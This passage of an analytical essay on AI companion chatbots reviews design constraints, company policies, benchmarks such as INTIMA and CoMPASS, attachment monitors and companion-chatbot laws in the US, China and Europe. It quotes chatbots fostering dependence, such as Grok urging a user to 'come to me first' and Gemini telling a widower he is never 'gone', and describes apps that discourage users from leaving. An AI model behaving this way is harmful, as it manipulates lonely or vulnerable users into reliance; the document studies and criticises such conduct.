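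Keeping sales out of personal conversation addresses the first two questions, because the user can tell who is selling and the persona has no hidden reason to favour a product. The closest evidence comes from Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study, where far fewer shoppers chose a sponsored book when the chatbot only listed it first than when it argued for it. The drawback for users is that the free version needs another source of funding.

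The last constraint is to notify users before changing a persona. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. After an update, the companion became colder and more distant. The user knew that it wasn't human but felt rejected and manipulated, grieved, and stopped using it altogether. Notice would have given the user time to save the conversations or say goodbye.

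There seems to be no published comparison of persona changes made with and without notice. Advance warning could prolong users' distress, which in Kirk and colleagues' trial rose mostly in the final week, when participants knew the end was coming.

This constraint can conflict with the first one. The update that hurt this user made the companion less warm, which a company might do to prevent attachment. The change may be good for future users but painful for those already attached. A company could reduce the conflict by giving new users the cooler persona first and letting existing users keep the old one for a while, though it would then still be selling a persona it considers unsafe.

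### What the companies promise and measure

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points to a principle called "No other objectives", under which OpenAI intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* adds that models should support and respect users' real-world relationships.

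In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including human agency. It also retired much of the detailed style guidance, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The commitments above predate this change, so their exact wording may no longer be in the Spec.

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Its standard for dependence resembles Frankfurt's account of autonomy, in that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to optimise for engagement. The difficulty with using endorsement as the standard is that a long relationship can shape what the person endorses.

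Both companies have also published measurements. Anthropic's researchers searched 1.5 million conversations for signs of disempowerment. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI defines this as signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. OpenAI reported that a GPT-5 update that October led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its desired behaviour.

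If 10 in 100 test replies had fallen short of OpenAI's standard before, between 2 and 3.5 would do so afterwards. The replies are a real improvement by that standard, but this doesn't show whether any user became less dependent. Clinicians helped to apply the standard, but OpenAI wrote it and ran the evaluation itself, so outside tests are a useful check.

### How models respond to attached users

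Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) created *INTIMA*, a benchmark, or fixed set of tests for comparing models. They drew 31 behaviours from 53 detailed Reddit posts about AI companionship and used three language models to write user messages showing each behaviour. The edited set has 368 messages. The models being tested reply to these messages, and a judge model classifies each reply as encouraging companionship, maintaining a boundary or doing neither.

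All the models tested, which were versions of Gemma, Phi, o3-mini and Claude from 2025 or earlier, encouraged companionship more often than they maintained boundaries. In one test message, the user tells the model that it is the only one who truly understands them. OpenAI's o3-mini replied that it was "always ready to listen", though it also mentioned support from other people. Claude said it was glad to help and gently encouraged the user to look after their human relationships.

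A reply that encourages companionship isn't necessarily harmful. In the INTIMA benchmark, Kaffee and colleagues count follow-up questions as a way of retaining users, but good listeners ask them too. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), which reuses INTIMA with three judges, notes that the original relied on one judge and a single sample. INTIMA also tests only one message at a time, whereas bonds and bad habits develop over many. In AnthroBench, another benchmark, for nine of 14 human-like behaviours, at least half the instances first appeared after the opening exchange.

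*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations, of up to 12 exchanges. Claude Sonnet 4 played four users, including Ray, a recently widowed retiree who starts with small talk. Depending on the condition, the user treated the model being tested more and more like a person, grew attached to it, became dependent on it, or did all three, even if the model pushed back. In a control condition, the user did none of these. The study ran each combination of user and condition five times on each of eight models available in April 2026, producing 800 conversations.

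Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored every reply on seven signals from 0 (maintains a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the behaviour). Averaged over all the conditions, the Claude judge gave these overall scores:

| Model | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 |
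| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 |
| An older Grok Fast | 0.99 |

In one of the worst replies, Grok 4.1 Fast told a user who asked about relying on it for decisions to "come to me first", because it was always available and needed no appointment. In another, Gemini 3 Flash told Ray that he was never "gone" from its perspective.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of the gaps between their scores. Claude Sonnet 4 played the users and was also the main judge, which might have favoured the two Claude models, but GPT-5.2 ranked the eight models in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.98). The highest score was 7.1 times the lowest with the Claude judge and only 2.4 times with GPT-5.2, which rarely gave a 0. The judges also disagreed about how many models got worse under pressure. When the user applied all three kinds of pressure at once, scores rose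 significantly for six of the eight models according to the Claude judge, and for four according to GPT-5.2.

These results show how far a model's behavior can depart from a written rule. OpenAI stated that it aimed for ChatGPT not to seek emotional bonds. GPT-5 did better than the Gemini and Grok models, but its score still rose by 0.24 under combined pressure, according to the Claude judge. Large and small models from the same company behaved similarly, so Singh and colleagues suspect that each company's training matters more than a model's size. That is likely, but they tested only two models from each company and didn't vary the training. Companies have since released newer models.

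A low score on CoMPASS doesn't make a model a good companion, since a model that answered every sad message with a helpline number would do very well. *CompanionBench* (2026) tries to distinguish real support, such as challenging someone when appropriate, from merely sounding warm. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, even though they were the most immersive.

Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, gave 32 models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure anxiety and avoidance in people's close relationships. Models have no partners, so their answers are at best a guide to their manner. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested some of them in conversation, but none of these scores measures the effects on real users.

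### Watching for attachment as it forms

Companies could also have a second model monitor conversations and step in when a user seems too attached. *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships* (Rath, Armstrong and Gorman, 2025) tested a simple version on 30 conversations written by Claude, each 20 messages long. Ten showed a parasocial relationship developing, ten showed a sycophantic chatbot but no parasocial relationship, and ten showed neither. After every message, Claude Opus 4.1 judged five times whether the conversation so far was parasocial. The table shows how many conversations the monitor would have blocked under three voting rules.

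| Votes needed to block | Parasocial (10) | Sycophantic (10) | Neither (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| At least three | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| At least one | 10 | 9 | 3 |

With all five votes required, the monitor made no mistakes and caught the parasocial conversations after 2.2 exchanges on average. But the test included only thirty conversations. By a standard calculation, a monitor with no false alarms in 20 conversations could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 14%, and one that missed none out of ten parasocial conversations could still have a true miss rate of about 25%. Models from the same family also wrote and judged the conversations, so the parasocial ones may have been easier to recognise than those of real users.

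Rath and colleagues tested whether a monitor can recognise parasocial conversations in scripts. They did not prevent or change any person's relationship, so the paper's title claims much more than they tested. In one case, the monitor flagged a user's opening message, which said that the media lie and that the chatbot was now the only source the user trusted. That is worrying, but it isn't obviously a parasocial relationship.

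Nguyen and colleagues studied conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They excluded pure role-play and checked the remaining 114 transcripts for 14 behaviours related to overreliance, such as deferring to the AI's judgment about one's feelings. At least one behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five transcripts contained 61% of the marked messages, so a monitor that looked for patterns over time could concentrate on a few people.

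The 63.2% figure is a poor estimate of how many users have a problem. The most common behaviour was sharing details of one's private life. Users also commonly treated the AI as a genuine companion, for example by asking about its life as a spy. Nguyen and colleagues found visible signs of harm in only 12 transcripts (10.5%), and don't claim that the behaviours caused it. The behaviours and harms also partly overlap by definition, since they count emotional dependence as a behaviour and dependency as a harm.

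They then tested three open models as detectors. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one setup met their standard for accuracy. However, they chose the best of many setups using the same data they tested them on, so the results would probably be worse on new conversations. The detectors missed every case of the other two behaviours, which were saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people and returning compulsively to the AI. These are among the most worrying signs, but they occurred only six times in total, too few for a fair test.

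The accuracy figures also come from test sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour, but the behaviours are much rarer in real use. A hypothetical detector might catch 90% of real cases and wrongly flag 5% of other messages. In a test set with 100 real cases and 400 other messages, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 20 false ones, so 82% of its alarms would be correct. One of the behaviours, trusting the AI's personal advice, appeared in about 1.6% of users' messages. At that rate, the same detector would raise 144 correct alarms and 492 false ones in 10,000 messages, so only 23% of its alarms would be correct.

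For this reason, a monitor shouldn't act on a single message. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding in steps to behaviours that recur and combine. Nobody has established what those steps should be. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is using court documents and simulated conversations to look for the right moment to intervene, but the team has no results yet.

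Monitoring has its own drawbacks for autonomy, because another system reads people's most private conversations. Rath and colleagues' monitor would either end the conversation or have the reply reworded. If it had replies reworded without telling anyone, the user would be under one more hidden influence.

A better monitor might work like a feature that Chen and Hiniker describe on the dating app Bumble, which detects nude images, blurs them and lets the recipient decide whether to look. The monitor could tell Daniel that he has asked Maya about his brother on nine of the last ten evenings, and ask whether he would like to talk to someone else about it.

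### How well tested each constraint is

In the table, "untested" means that no published test is known. Companies constantly test changes on their users but rarely publish the results, so they may already have some of the missing answers.

| Constraint | Question it mainly serves | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Less relationship-seeking behaviour | Reasons | Tested on users for a month |
| No claims of human life or feeling | Noticing | Tested on users only together with other cues |
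| Disclosure at the start | Noticing | Tested on users in short sessions |
| Repeated reminders | Noticing | Untested |
| Clean exit from a conversation | Leaving | Tested on users in single chats |
| Break prompts and time limits | Leaving | Untested |
| Encouragement towards other people | Reasons, leaving | Tested only on models |
| Prompts to get a second opinion | Reasons | Untested |
| User control of memory | Noticing, leaving | Untested (users have tried memory on and off) |
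| No selling by the persona | Noticing, reasons | Tested on users choosing a book |
| Notice before a persona changes | Leaving | Untested |
| Automated monitors | Depends on the response | Tested only on models and past conversations |

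## What laws require of companion chatbots

Legislators have made some of these constraints compulsory, mostly for children and mostly before anyone had tested them. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) counted twelve US states with laws on companion chatbots by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. China's national rules have applied since 15 July 2026. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) reports that the US Congress has done little to regulate AI and that President Trump has warned states not to regulate it.

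### Notices and crisis protocols

All twelve state laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. New York's first law, in force since 5 November 2025, requires little more. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires an operator to give the notice at the start of an interaction, though it need not repeat this opening notice on the same day, and at least every three hours as the interaction continues. The crisis protocol must detect suicidal statements and refer the user to a service such as the 988 hotline. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 per day for a violation.

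California's first law took effect on 1 January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, so it may not apply to an app whose users obviously know what they are talking to. Operators must publish their crisis protocol and, from July 2027, report how often they refer users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

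- tell the user that the chatbot is an AI
- remind the user every three hours to take a break
- take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct.

Anyone whom a violation injures can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

A second California law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, replaces the state's three duties towards known minors with much stricter ones. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties start on 1 July. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), does not delay the removal of the old duties. On a plain reading, California will therefore have weaker rules for known minors in the first half of 2027 than it has now, although the crisis protocol and the general notice will remain.

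### When an assistant counts as a companion

Most people who turn to AI for company use general-purpose assistants, and whether a law covers that use largely depends on how it defines a companion. For example, the definition could determine whether the law applies when a woman talks to ChatGPT every night about her divorce.

| Law | What brings a chatbot under the law | Does it reach her assistant? |
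|---|---|---|
| California, both laws | It gives human-like replies, can meet social needs and can sustain a relationship | Probably |
| New York, 2025 law | Its design simulates a sustained relationship | Arguable |
| New York, law starting in 2027 | It gives ongoing, adaptive replies in natural language | Yes |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska | It simulates human conversation and interaction | Probably |
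| China | It imitates a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction | Depends on the feature |

California's law applies to chatbots based on what they can do, regardless of what the company sells them for. It exempts bots that people use "only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but people also use ChatGPT for other purposes. For this reason, Eichen and Leong expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

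New York's 2025 law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, defines a companion by its design. The system must simulate a relationship by doing three things: remembering earlier sessions to personalise the interaction, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A company could argue that its assistant is exempt, or that the assistant raises feelings only when the user does. The argument would be harder to make if the company also advertised the assistant as somebody to talk to.

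China exempts services such as work assistants and question answering from its companion chatbot rules if they don't involve ongoing emotional interaction. A company can therefore reduce its obligations by keeping companion features separate from these services. When ByteDance's chatbot Doubao retired its custom personas, its notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). A user could probably still talk to the ordinary assistant about her divorce. Regulators would have to decide whether a year of such talks counts as ongoing emotional interaction.

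### What a chatbot may not say to a child

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not provide to minors. If Daniel were 15, the list would rule out much of what Maya said to him over their five evenings:

- "I once went a year without speaking to my sister" suggests that she is human.
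- "Did you ring your brother?" uses something personal that he told her in an earlier session.
- "How did today go?" is probably an unsolicited question about his emotions.
- "Anyone who loves you would understand that" is arguably both a personal opinion and flattery.

The other banned features include encouraging secrecy, promoting self-harm and claiming any personal or professional relationship with the user.

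The evidence supports some items on the list better than others. The rule against sycophancy has good support, but memory of past chats made little difference to closeness in the trials that tested it. The memory ban could also do harm. It covers anything a child said about their health in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago, with no exception for safety, so a chatbot apparently couldn't use a suicidal message from the day before. The ban on suggesting that the chatbot is a "real or fictional" human character also seems too broad, since it appears to stop a history tutor chatbot from playing Abraham Lincoln.

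These limits apply to every user in New York until the operator has checked that the user is an adult. Users can't pass the check just by stating that they are over 18. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, the return of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

Adam's Law has a similar list, but requires "reasonable measures" to prevent the behaviour instead of banning it outright. With a child, a chatbot should not claim to have emotions, express romantic interest, praise excessively or encourage reliance on it for emotional support. It should not discourage breaks or suggest that the child needs to come back often. By default, the chatbot sends children no push notifications, carries no memory between conversations, and limits use to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. Unlike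 New York's law, Adam's Law lets the chatbot keep information needed for the child's safety.

Operators must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue too, but they can claim for emotional harm only if the distress is serious.

As Tobey and colleagues describe it, Connecticut's law goes further by barring a company from offering a companion chatbot to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A company could therefore break the law before its chatbot had said anything harmful.

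### China's rules on dependence

China's rules limit emotional dependence in adults as well as children. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them article by article. Providers may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence and damage their real relationships. They also may not emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, or design a service to replace real social contact.

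Some duties are specific enough to check. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not continue the conversation to keep them from leaving. This would rule out most farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in popular apps. Providers must let users copy and delete their chat histories and, if they can, give notice before closing a service. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and show a pop-up about the AI if someone seems too dependent.

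China's rules bar minors from having virtual partners or virtual relatives, and they require a guardian's consent before children under 14 use any other service the rules cover. Providers must also give older users guidance on healthy use. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they "only wanted to chat with AI" and not with real people. Agreeing with that statement does not mean they have given up their friends.

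The general bans are vague. It is unclear in advance how much warmth is excessive, and a provider might argue that dependence doesn't count if the user's friendships are intact. The same article forbids content that violates "socialist core values", so the regulator that protects users from manipulation also polices what they can discuss.

The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. A fine that size is trivial for ByteDance or Alibaba. Providers have stronger reasons to comply because the authorities can order them to shut a service down, and large services must submit safety assessments.

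### Europe's broader laws

The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for companion chatbots, so it applies to them and to general assistants alike. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

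Both bans require significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. A chatbot's plea that keeps someone chatting for another minute wouldn't qualify, although months of such pleas to a vulnerable person might. The first ban covers techniques that distort behavior even if that wasn't the aim, but the wording "purposefully manipulative" makes it uncertain how the ban applies to a model that learned to discourage users from leaving without anyone planning it. The second ban's list of vulnerabilities does not include loneliness.

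Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which was scheduled to take effect in August 2026, requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. As in California, a companion app may have to disclose little more if its users all know that it is an AI.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly regulates search engines and services where users share content with one another. It can therefore cover a platform where people publish characters for others to use, but may not cover a chatbot that only talks to one person at a time. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by applying the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That change would not restrict a persona that acts possessively toward its user but stays within the law. Services that the Act covers must also protect children from material that encourages suicide or self-harm, and the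 regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue.

### Findings, settlements and allegations

In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's owner, Luka, €5 million, two years after ordering the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority found that Luka had lacked a legal basis for its data processing and had no working age checks. It did not rule on whether the persona had made anyone dependent.

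The Florida mother's suit against Character.AI ended without a court deciding whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, treating the app as a product whose design could be defective. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this case and several others brought by families.

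In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots, protect children and make money from engagement. The commission issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so it was not accusing any of the companies of breaking the law.

In the largest state case, eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026. Levy reports that they alleged ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection law. The case had only just begun when Levy wrote about it.

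All of these cases rely on older laws about data, products or unfair business practices, or on older powers of investigation. Companies therefore already faced some legal risk before any state wrote a law on companion chatbots. The cases don't show how a court would interpret a rule against flattery or "encouraging reliance".

### Which rules reach the money

Some legal duties restrict what companies can earn from attachment, while others leave it as profitable as before.

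| Approach | Main examples | Effect on income from attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Twelve US states, EU, China | Little |
| Crisis protocols | Twelve US states, China | Little |
| Age limits | China's ban on virtual partners for minors | Removes some income from children |
| Bans on manipulation | EU, China | Potentially large, but violations are hard to prove |
| Limits on fostering dependence | China for everyone; New York and California for children | Direct |

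The clearest commercial rules are in Adam's Law. A chatbot may not ask a child for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship", and the operator may not use what the child confides to target ads. If a girl tells the chatbot that she wants running shoes, the company can show her a labelled ad for shoes, but it can't target her with a diet product because she said she feels ugly. The purchase rule doesn't cover a chatbot that expresses delight at a present without saying that the relationship depends on it.

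Most companies that sell AI companionship will be exempt from California's audits until 2032. The exemption applies to operators with annual revenue below $500 million, far more than all companion apps together were on track to earn in 2025. The audits will therefore cover the large assistants but not the companionship specialists, which makes a small-firm exemption less suitable here than in many other industries. Exempt firms must still follow the rest of the law.

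None of the US duties towards adults stops a company from selling affection or having the persona recommend a sponsor's tablets. General advertising law may require the company to disclose the payment, but in the bookshop experiment disclosure left most of the persuasive effect intact.

### Free speech, privacy and adult choice

American courts are wary of laws that restrict speech because of its content, and New York's list is largely about what a chatbot may say. Children have free-speech rights too. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. In 2025, however, it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. Supporters of the chatbot laws can argue that a persona's manner is part of a product's design, which the judge in Florida did not rule out. That argument seems strongest for rules on payments and notifications,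 and weakest for New York's bans on opinions and fictional characters.

Companies have also objected. In April 2026, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed an earlier version of Adam's Law unless legislators amended it, but called it "an important step in the right direction". The state Senate approved the final version 39–0.

Treating children differently raises a privacy objection, because a company must first find out who they are. California's approach is fairly modest for apps, since the phone's operating system passes on only an age bracket. But under rules the state has proposed, users who open a chatbot in a browser may have to undergo facial age estimation or show identification. New York requires at least one method of checking age that either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Operators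 there must generally delete the age data immediately after the check.

Crisis rules create a different privacy problem. China requires users to provide details such as a guardian or emergency contact, and the provider must contact that person if the user's life seems to be in danger. This could save someone, but it could also discourage people who talk to a persona because they can't talk to their family. Adam's Law handles this better by letting a company connect a child to a helpline instead of telling a parent. The company also doesn't have to tell a parent if doing so could put the child at risk of serious harm.

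One objection, based on adult choice, is that protective rules can take away something people value. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. China's rules did not ban relationships like hers, since they forbid virtual partners only for minors, but several large platforms withdrew their personas anyway. A company may remove a feature for everyone if it finds compliance expensive or the rules unclear.

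Privacy and adult choice can also conflict. Adam's Law lets operators skip age checks if they give all users the children's protections. An adult like Ruth would then keep her anonymity but get a companion that can't express affection and stops after an hour. If the operator checks ages instead, she can have the companion she wants but may have to prove that she is an adult. Rules on clean exits, advance notice and copying one's chats avoid this conflict because a company can apply them to everyone without making the companion less warm.
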